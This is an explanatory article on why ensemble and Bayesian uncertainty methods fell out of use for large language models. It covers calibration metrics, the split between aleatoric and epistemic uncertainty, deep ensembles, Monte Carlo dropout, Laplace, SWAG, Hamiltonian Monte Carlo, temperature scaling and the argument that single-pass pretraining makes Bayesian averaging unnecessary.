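# Why Ensemble and Bayesian Uncertainty Methods Faded from Frontier Language Models

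## What an uncertainty estimate says about a prediction

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that studies how far to trust a model's prediction. An uncertainty estimate is a number that comes with a prediction, such as the 20% in a 20% chance of rain. People use it to weigh the possible outcomes and their consequences, to decide when a person should take over from the model, and to choose what data to collect next.

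Until about 2020, researchers usually got such a number from a neural network by measuring how much the outputs of several versions of it differed. They either trained the same network several times from different random starts (a deep ensemble) or ran one network many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a paper on catching the errors of small language models, still describes these two as the standard ways to measure disagreement. Both require several runs for each answer, and an ensemble also requires several rounds of training.

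For the largest language models, which power today's chat assistants, a developer trains one network at great expense, and every answer comes from that network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, reports that most recent work has replaced the older statistical methods with approximations that need less computation, because of the amount of data and parameters involved. Confidence estimates now usually come from the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text, or from a percentage that it writes into its answer.

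### Scoring a probability

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for one input. A language model's outputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After the text "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. The highest probability, 0.80, is the model's confidence in its top answer.

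Confidence is useful if it matches how often the answers are right. This property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Written out, the condition is

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

It applies to a collection of predictions. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

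Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the condition into a measurement. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right. With one bin for each confidence level, the accuracies are 0.80 and 0.65, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE is 0.04. The ECE halves because the underconfidence in the second group cancels part of the overconfidence in the first.

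A model that has learned almost nothing can also have a low ECE. If half of all answers to a quiz are right, a forecaster who gives each answer a 50% chance of being right has an ECE of zero. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that a model that outputs the average outcome for every input is perfectly calibrated.

Proper scoring rules guard against this. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, defines a strictly proper rule as one whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score is the best-known example. In its binary form it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For answers that are truly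 right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while exaggerating to 0.9 costs 0.25. (Resin's version for many classes adds up the squared differences over all of them, so with two classes it is twice as large.)

The forecaster who always reports 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the quiz. A rival reports 95% for half of the answers, of which 90% are right, and 5% for the other half, of which 10% are right. The rival has a worse ECE, 0.05, but a far better Brier score, about 0.09. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a baseline for four-option questions, which is the score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% every time: 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen commercial language models they tested had stated confidences that scored worse than this baseline. The paper treats a lower Brier score as better calibration,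 which is slightly imprecise because the score also improves when a model separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

Resin's own experiment shows that a method can reduce calibration error while making predictions worse. The experiment compares methods for correcting the probabilities of image classifiers after training. On a benchmark with ten classes, one method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score to a seventh of its original value. But the whole score, for which lower is better, more than doubled, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a benchmark with a hundred classes, the same method reduced accuracy from 78% to 48%.

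A second proper scoring rule, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the next word is "Canberra", the model above has a log loss of −log₂ 0.80 = 0.32 bits. If the next word is "Sydney", the loss is 2.74 bits. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is 6.64 bits for an outcome to which the model gave 1%, and it has no upper limit, whereas the binary Brier score never exceeds 1.

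Developers also use log loss to train language models. In pretraining, they adjust a model's weights to lower its log loss on the next token over an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to recalibrate 45 saved versions of openly available models and lowered their log loss by less than 0.34%. Post-training can disturb this calibration, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF distorts a model's internal probabilities.

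### Two reasons for a 50/50 answer

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. For one drawing, it gives each label a probability of 0.5. People may be split over the drawing, or nearly everyone may see a rabbit but the network was trained on too few examples to learn that.

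In the first situation the uncertainty is aleatoric. It remains even for a perfect predictor with the same input, because the outcome itself varies. In the second it is epistemic, which means it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a larger model could reduce it. Both kinds occur in language models. When a user asks for the opening line of a story, the uncertainty is aleatoric because many answers are equally good, and no amount of training will reduce them to one. Uncertainty about an event after the training data end is epistemic, because the question has one answer that the model lacks.

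The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model can observe. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. If the model has no measurements of the throw, its best forecast is 50/50 and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Given precise measurements, physics determines how the coin lands, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from not having learned the physics.

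Comparing models is a way to separate the two kinds. The usual tool is entropy, which for a predictive distribution with probabilities p is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It equals the average log loss the model would suffer if its probabilities were exactly right, so it is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50/50 one. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard split for an ensemble:

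entropy of the averaged prediction = mean entropy of the members + disagreement.

Researchers commonly interpret the mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They often call the disagreement term mutual information.

Suppose two models classify the same drawing as a rabbit or a duck. In case A, both models give each option 50%. In case B, the first gives 99% to rabbit and the second gives 99% to duck.

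| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, rabbit/duck | 50/50 | 99/1 |
| Model 2, rabbit/duck | 50/50 | 1/99 |
| Averaged prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean entropy of the two models | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The 0.08 in case B is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 for both models. Subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.92.

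The averaged prediction alone is not enough to distinguish the cases, and neither is a 50/50 output from a single model. Applying the formula to one model does not help, because the average of one prediction is the prediction itself, so the disagreement is zero for every input. Good calibration does not help either. If a calibrated model gives 50/50 to 1,000 drawings, about 500 will be rabbits, whether every drawing is ambiguous or every drawing is obvious to anyone who has learned the difference. The distinction matters in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that when the system chooses by total entropy, part of the labelling effort goes to inputs that will stay noisy however many labels they get.

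Disagreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement, though. In case B, at least one of the two models must be badly wrong, so there is something to learn. In case A, we can't conclude that there is nothing to learn, because both models may give 50/50 simply from having learned nothing about this kind of drawing. Two models that both give 99% to duck may also both be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that any ignorance shared by all ensemble members ends up in the mean entropy, which is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty.

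*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more training data of the same sort may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two types of input. Labels for the first type are independent coin flips, while a single hidden coin flip fixes the label for every input of the second type. The training data contain only the first type. A model given an input of the second type has one bit of uncertainty, and the entropy measure counts all of it as epistemic because anyone who knew the hidden flip would have none. More data of the first type would not reduce this uncertainty, but one labelled example of the second type would remove it all. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore be described as what more data could reduce only if the data may come from somewhere new. Young also proves that when training drives every member of an ensemble to the same ideal prediction,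 here 50/50, the measured disagreement falls to zero even though the models are just as ignorant of the hidden flip.

The size of the disagreement term can also be misleading. A common way to represent complete ignorance is a very large ensemble whose members give every probability from 0 to 1 equally often. Its disagreement is about 0.28 bits, less than a third of the figure in case B. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect because they expect a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be highest when ignorance is greatest. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) notes that disagreement also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Two models can therefore disagree by at most 1 bit and five by at most about 2.3 bits, even over a vocabulary of 100,000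 tokens.

### Averaging over weights

The older methods drew much of their justification from Bayesian statistics, which starts with several candidate models and updates how plausible each one is. Suppose the two models in case B are two possible settings of one network's weights, and both are equally plausible at the start. Their starting plausibilities, ½ and ½, are the prior. A passer-by then labels the drawing a rabbit. The first setting gave that label a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.01. These are the likelihoods. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, which is 0.99 for the first setting and 0.01 for the second. The probability that the next passer-by also sees a rabbit is now 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98.

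In case A, the same label leaves the next prediction at 50/50, because both settings gave it a probability of 0.5 and the posterior therefore equals the prior. Osband and colleagues use this difference to test whether a system can tell ambiguity from ignorance, by asking for the joint probability of two labels. The probability of two rabbit labels in a row is 0.25 in case A and 0.49 in case B. Multiplying a conventional network's separate predictions gives 0.25 in both cases.

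A real network has a continuum of weight settings instead of two. Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis sets out the general form in its chapter *The Language of Uncertainty*. The prior p(w) describes which weights w are plausible before any data arrive, and is often a bell curve around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with those weights would give to the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

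p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

To predict an output y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

When many weight settings remain plausible given the data and give different answers for x, the average spreads out, as in case B. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and this spread shrinks. But the average covers only the networks that the chosen architecture can express. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that if the true predictor lies outside that family, the resulting error never appears as disagreement, because every setting in the average shares it.

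Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Practical methods replace it with an average over a few weight settings, or with an approximation that is easier to compute. Ordinary training is the extreme case because it keeps only one weight setting, which is equivalent to giving that setting a posterior probability of 1.

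## How deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks measured uncertainty

With S weight settings, the approximate Bayesian model average is

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s), for s = 1 to S.

The methods differ in how they find the settings w₁ to w_S. Each one requires training, memory for the weights, and forward passes, which are the runs of a network that produce one answer.

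### Training several networks

Researchers had long averaged several networks to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the same procedure as a source of uncertainty estimates:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, as the training objective.
2. Start M copies of one architecture from different random weights.
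3. Train each copy separately on all the data, in a different random order.
4. Average the predicted probabilities, counting every copy equally.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of five networks (M = 5). Starting each network from different random weights and shuffling its training data made the networks different enough. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a classical alternative, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

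For a numerical output, each network predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The variance of the ensemble's prediction is

σ*² = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m.

Suppose two networks in an ensemble estimate a house's value at $200,000 and $240,000, each with a standard deviation of $10,000. With prices in thousands of dollars, the average variance is 100 and the variance of the means is 400, for a total of 500. The ensemble's estimate is therefore $220,000 with a standard deviation of about $22,000, and four fifths of the variance comes from the disagreement between the two networks.

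On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, one network's top answer was wrong for 22.2% of images. An ensemble of five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and ten reduced it to 18.7%. Log loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, so five networks gave nearly 90% of the improvement that ten did. An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, M times the memory and M forward passes per answer. Training the networks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

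### Leaving dropout on

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally switch it off after training and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The user runs the same input through the network T times, with different units at zero each time, and collects the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a single numerical output,

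mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷ_t

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − mean².

The constant 1/τ represents noise in the data, and the rest of the variance is the spread between runs.

Each pattern of zeros that dropout produces amounts to a different weight setting. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout in effect fits this collection of settings to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts probabilities on whole functions. A network trained with dropout could therefore produce an approximate Bayesian average without retraining. Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run, one set of weights and T forward passes, which can run in parallel.

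Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then tested them on a point far beyond the data. The network predicted an absurd value with high confidence when dropout was off, and a value that was still absurd but had a wide spread around it when dropout was on.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression datasets, using Gal and Ghahramani's published results for dropout. The ensembles had better average log loss on eight datasets, and dropout had smaller average prediction error on eight, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The ensembles' advantage was clearer on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained both methods on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, for which every answer is wrong. Dropout still classified some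 letters with nearly 100% confidence. The ensemble's predictions became much more spread out as the number of networks grew, though its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Fitting a distribution around one solution

Other methods train a single network and estimate how far its weights could move without spoiling the fit to the data. Variational inference learns this during training. In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training minimizes

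F = KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)].

Here q is the product of all the bell curves. The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q differs from the prior. The second measures how badly networks drawn from q fit the data. At each step the algorithm draws random noise ε, sets every weight to w = μ + σε, computes the gradient much as in ordinary training, and adjusts both μ and σ. The method doubles the number of parameters, and each prediction averages several networks drawn from q. It performed about as well as ordinary dropout on handwritten digits. But in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) note that variational methods are hard to train on larger architectures.

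The Laplace approximation starts after training has finished. The usual training objective, log loss plus a penalty on large weights, equals the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. Ordinary training therefore ends near a peak of the posterior, w*. The method measures how sharply the loss L curves upwards around that point and fits a bell curve with the same curvature:

p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*.

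For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. A curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1, because the data constrain the weight less.

The matrix H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a billion weights give 10¹⁸ entries. Practical versions ignore most of the pairs or treat only some of the weights as uncertain. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) recommends applying the method to the last layer alone. In the paper's timings, this took almost no longer than a single network, while ensembles, variational inference and a stochastic sampling method took two to five times as long, both to train and to make predictions.

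SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, gets its bell curve from the path that training takes. Maddox and colleagues continue training a finished network with a high, constant step size, so that its weights wander around the solution instead of settling. They record the average position θ, the variance of each weight, and the last K deviations from the running average. These define the approximate posterior

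N(θ, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank)),

where Σ_diag contains the separate variances and Σ_low-rank describes how weights moved together. The procedure stores K + 2 copies of the weights. It gave better log loss than Monte Carlo dropout and a version of Laplace on standard image benchmarks. But Daxberger and colleagues found that it nearly doubled training time, and that averaging the recommended 30 samples made predictions more than ten times as expensive as those of one network.

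### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the current weight setting as a particle on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If this runs for long enough, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, algorithms of this family need only a function proportional to the posterior. The likelihood times the prior is such a function, so the intractable term p(D) does not have to be computed.

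Each small step of the sampler requires a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the work over 512 of Google's AI chips. Their main image experiment used a 20-layer network and 40,960 small photographs in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. One sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains, or independent runs of the sampler, drew 290 samples from each and kept 240. In total, the sampling took about 61 million epochs, or passes through the training data. They presented the method as a research tool for checking approximations that need less computation, and did not recommend it for practical use.

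The 720 samples kept from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave better accuracy and log loss than an ensemble of 50 networks, and the same was true on a hundred-class image benchmark and on film reviews. Calibration error was about equal. The samples were also slightly better at recognizing unfamiliar images. The probability that a randomly chosen familiar image got higher confidence than a randomly chosen photograph of a house number was 0.88 with the samples and 0.85 with the ensemble. A specialized detector that does not use a posterior scored 0.99.

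Even this posterior is not quite exact. Izmailov and colleagues found that one chain captured almost as much variety as all three for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the ten-class benchmark. But some individual weights differed greatly between chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that the chains' accuracy on some kinds of damaged images differed by up to 8%, which suggests that the chains had explored different regions of the posterior.

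### The cheap rival

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper on calibration, corrects a single network's confidence with one number. A classifier produces a score z for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a temperature T first:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two answers have scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95% at T = 1. If such answers are right only 82% of the time on held-out data, dividing the scores by T = 2 corrects the overconfidence, because exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + 1) = 0.82. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out examples. Changing T doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

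| Method | Training | Stored weights | Forward passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 run | 1 copy and one number | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | M runs | M copies | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | 1 copy | T |
| Variational inference | 1 slower run | 2 numbers per weight | S |
| Laplace on the last layer | 1 run and a curvature calculation | 1 copy and small matrices | About 1 |
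| SWAG | 1 run and extra epochs | K + 2 copies | S |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (ten-class experiment) | About 61 million epochs | 720 copies | 720 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a single model's output, so it cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A 50/50 prediction stays 50/50 at every temperature, whichever kind of uncertainty produced it. The method also applies the same correction to every input, however unfamiliar.

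Daxberger and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on several classification tasks where the data differed from the training data, such as detecting tumours in tissue slides from new hospitals. It was much better calibrated than an uncorrected network, but only competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles. In a separate test with unfamiliar images, it lowered a network's confidence in general, from an average of 76% to 69%, but hardly improved the network's ability to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On the measure described above, that ability rose from 92.1% to 92.2%, while an ensemble reached 94.0%.

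### Corrupted images and cold posteriors

Deep ensembles owed much of their reputation to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), which compared methods under distribution shift. One of its tests applied 16 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to photographs from a ten-class dataset. Ensembles performed better than the Bayesian methods in the comparison. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) gave two reasons why this result did not count against the Bayesian approach. Those Bayesian methods explored the area around a single solution, whereas an ensemble finds several separate ones. Ensembles also used more computation, and the Bayesian methods might have performed better than them if given the same amount.

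Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with the same 16 corruptions and included Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gave them a nearly exact posterior. It performed best of all the methods they tried on familiar data but worst on the corrupted images. When the corruption was heavy, even one conventionally trained network beat it. This suggests that poor approximation of the posterior does not explain why Bayesian methods struggled with this kind of shift.

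Wenzel and colleagues had raised a different doubt in 2020. They found that Bayesian networks predicted better with a sharpened, or "cold", posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T), with T below 1.

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, while temperature scaling acts on the scores for one prediction. If two weight settings have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, setting T to ½ sharpens the distribution by squaring both and rescaling them to 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 1, the correct Bayesian value, Wenzel and colleagues' networks did worse than a single ordinary network. This was troubling because averaging over the true posterior gives the best expected predictions when the model and prior are right. If sharpening improves the predictions, that suggests the model or prior is wrong, or the sampling is poor.

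Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried, and lower temperatures slightly improved only the calibration error. One intuitive explanation is that augmentation gives the network more evidence than the formula counts, so the posterior should be narrower than the formula makes it. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) mention another explanation in *Position*, that the networks assume more noise in the labels than there is.

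This reply supports the ordinary posterior only when image classifiers are trained without data augmentation, and many practitioners use augmentation because it usually improves accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues also found that sharpening the posterior made predictions considerably more robust to corrupted images, on which their sampled posterior performed worst.

### Which of these methods are Bayesian?

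Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and many researchers took the ensembles' success as evidence against Bayesian methods. Wilson disagreed, arguing that an ensemble is a rough way to compute the Bayesian integral. Ordinary training approximates the posterior by a single point, while an ensemble uses several points in different places. On this view, adding a network helps most when it fits the data well but predicts differently from the others.

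Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, answer nine objections to treating deep ensembles as Bayesian. One is that ensembles weight their members equally rather than by posterior probability. They reply that the members have very similar losses, so the proper weights would be nearly equal. Another is that adding members never makes the ensemble's average converge to the exact Bayesian average. They reply that this is also true of the Laplace approximation and of variational inference in practice, which are generally considered Bayesian.

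Their evidence includes a small regression problem for which they closely approximated the true average using 5,000 samples. An ensemble's predictions moved steadily closer to that average as it grew to 50 networks. Drawing more samples from a variational posterior barely helped, because they all came from near one solution and made nearly the same predictions. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that, on corrupted images, the ensemble's predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the predictions from variational inference were.

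Ensembles can thus approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods with "Bayesian" in their name. But this does not explain their success on corrupted images, where they did better than the average they are supposed to approximate. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that a more faithful approximation can perform worse when training and test data differ. The robustness of ensembles to corruption therefore does not imply that closer Bayesian approximations would be robust too.

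Dropout has a weaker claim to being Bayesian, and researchers including Ian Osband and Loïc Le Folgoc have disputed it. Wilson and Izmailov point out that Monte Carlo dropout does not converge to a single model even when the true posterior does. For example, suppose a network has one weight, which dropout keeps at its learned value m with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets to zero. The variance of the weight is 0.9 × 0.1 × m² = 0.09m². For a given m, this is the same after a hundred training examples as after a million, whereas a posterior would narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data, so dropout with a preset rate looks more like an ensemble of networks that share weights. Later versions of the method learn the dropout rate from the data, which answers part of the objection.

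Monte Carlo dropout may still produce useful warnings, as it did for the carbon dioxide measurements. But part of the spread in its predictions reflects a setting the developer chose, so users have less reason to read that spread as how much the network has left to learn.

### Why uptake stalled

Papamarkou and 24 colleagues, who want Bayesian deep learning to succeed, concede that mainstream adoption has been slow, mainly because the methods are hard to scale up. Methods that sample from the posterior converge more slowly than ordinary training because they have to explore many good solutions instead of finding one. Laplace, SWAG and most variational methods need less compute but describe only one of these solutions. Priors are also hard to choose, because the individual weights of a large network have no obvious meaning and nobody has clear beliefs about what values they should take.

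Papamarkou and colleagues also argue that if uncertainty estimates cost much more than ordinary predictions, developers may be wiser to spend the money on a more accurate model. Ensemble members can train in parallel, but Papamarkou and colleagues say that even leading companies struggle to find enough processors to train a single large model.

Cost explains why developers don't train five copies of their largest language models. It explains less well why they neglect the last-layer Laplace approximation, which adds little computation to an already trained network. Daxberger and colleagues attributed the method's unpopularity to misconceptions, including the belief that it requires a lot of computation and is hard to implement. Their own results suggest a simpler reason, since its calibration was about as good as that of temperature scaling, which takes a few lines of code. Monte Carlo dropout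 has a separate problem, because developers have largely stopped using dropout when pretraining language models.

In November 2024, Bayesian researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss their field's role. Their report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* (Fortuin, Khan and colleagues), again lists poor posterior approximations and inflexible priors as problems, and adds a lack of suitable benchmarks. It also criticizes researchers for expecting too much of Bayesian methods and overlooking simpler tools, such as rescaling a model's confidence after training or using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers instead of one. According to the report, people lost faith in Bayesian methods when they delivered less than their advocates had promised.

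Participants still considered uncertainty estimates a key advantage of the Bayesian approach, but admitted that other methods can sometimes provide them. They thought a more distinctive advantage was being able to update a model on new data without fully retraining it. In a debate on the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs", supporters argued that the field would lose its relevance if it could not handle large language models. Opponents pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data. Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London argued that heavy computation isn't inherent to the approach. Li's group had designed Bayesian networks that in theory need less time and memory than ordinary ones, but hadn't yet made them run faster on real hardware. Several participants thought the most promising use for large models was in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a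 trained network with a small dataset, which leaves more uncertainty about the weights.

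## Does training on each text only once make Bayesian averaging unnecessary?

Developers of large language models don't average over weights, partly because it takes too much compute. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) argues that averaging would also have little left to improve. With a small dataset, developers have to train on the same examples many times. For pretraining, there is often so much text that they only have enough compute to go through it once, and Aitchison argues that this removes the problem Bayesian methods were meant to solve. Aitchison also co-wrote Papamarkou's defence of Bayesian deep learning, so this argument doesn't come from an opponent of these methods.

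### The argument

Let Q_w(y | x) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to the next token y after the text x, and let θ* be the unknown process that produces real text. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Repeated training on finite data leads to false certainty. The training loss on N examples is −(1/N) Σ log Q_w(y_i | x_i). If every x_i is different, this loss is lowest when the network gives each observed y_i a probability of 1. The best-fitting network therefore has no uncertainty left about any of its training examples.
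2. Bayesian averaging corrects this by minimizing the expected loss on new data. That loss is L(w) = −E[log Q_w(y | x)], with the expectation taken over fresh text from θ*. Nobody knows θ*, but one can average the loss over the posterior p(θ | D). The prediction that minimizes this average is the Bayesian model average, Q*(y | x) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.
3. A single pass minimizes the same loss without a posterior. At each step, the developer computes −(1/B) Σ log Q_w(y_i | x_i) on a batch of B new examples. Because the current weights do not depend on these examples, the expected value of the result is exactly L(w), and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L(w).
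4. With small enough steps, ordinary pretraining will therefore reach a local minimum of L(w). There is no good reason to expect Bayesian inference to reduce overfitting or improve calibration any further.

The third premise fails once a second pass begins, because the weights have already adapted to each example. The loss on an example is then usually lower than on new text, so it underestimates L(w).

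*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) had made the same point about sampling when many passes were still normal. By Komatsuzaki's count, OpenAI's first GPT model trained for 100 epochs and Google's BERT for 40. In the paper's experiments, small models trained either for ten epochs or once on ten times as much text. Single-pass training reached the best loss of the ten-epoch runs 1.9 to 3.3 times faster.

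### One pass or early stopping?

There is good evidence that many passes over the same text do harm. In an experiment from *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement* (2026), two small language models trained repeatedly on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Their loss on held-out text was lowest after about five passes and had risen by about 4 bits per token by the 32nd.

But the harm from repeating text builds up slowly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text for models of up to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models with 300. So although a second pass breaks Aitchison's third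 premise, it makes little difference to the loss.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead attributes the good calibration of pretrained language models to when developers stop training. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while image classifier developers care more about accuracy and often continue as held-out loss gets worse. A model at a minimum of held-out loss should be roughly calibrated, because correcting any simple miscalibration would lower the loss further. If predictions made with 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time, lowering the confidence to 80% would reduce their average log loss from 0.79 to 0.72 bits.

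If this explanation is right, a model trained for three epochs but stopped before it overfits should also be calibrated, because a single pass is only one way to avoid overfitting.

### The same objective can give different predictions

Aitchison's conclusion requires more than a shared objective. Two methods that minimize the same loss will agree given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, but they can differ a lot when there is little evidence.

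Suppose a rare phrase appears three times in the training text, always followed by the same word. A single score z, which starts at 0, determines the probability of that word, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Repeated training pushes the probability towards 100%. A Bayesian who starts by considering every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible arrives at 80%. The result of a single pass depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step:

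| Method | Probability of the word after three examples |
|---|---|
| Many passes | Approaches 100% |
| Bayesian average | 80% |
| One pass, learning rate 0.1 | 54% |
| One pass, learning rate 1 | 76% |
| One pass, learning rate 10 | 99% |

All three single-pass runs used unbiased gradients. Aitchison assumes small steps, but here small steps mean the model has hardly learned from the evidence. This problem disappears for common phrases, because a large corpus has plenty of data about them, but it remains for the many facts that appear only a few times.

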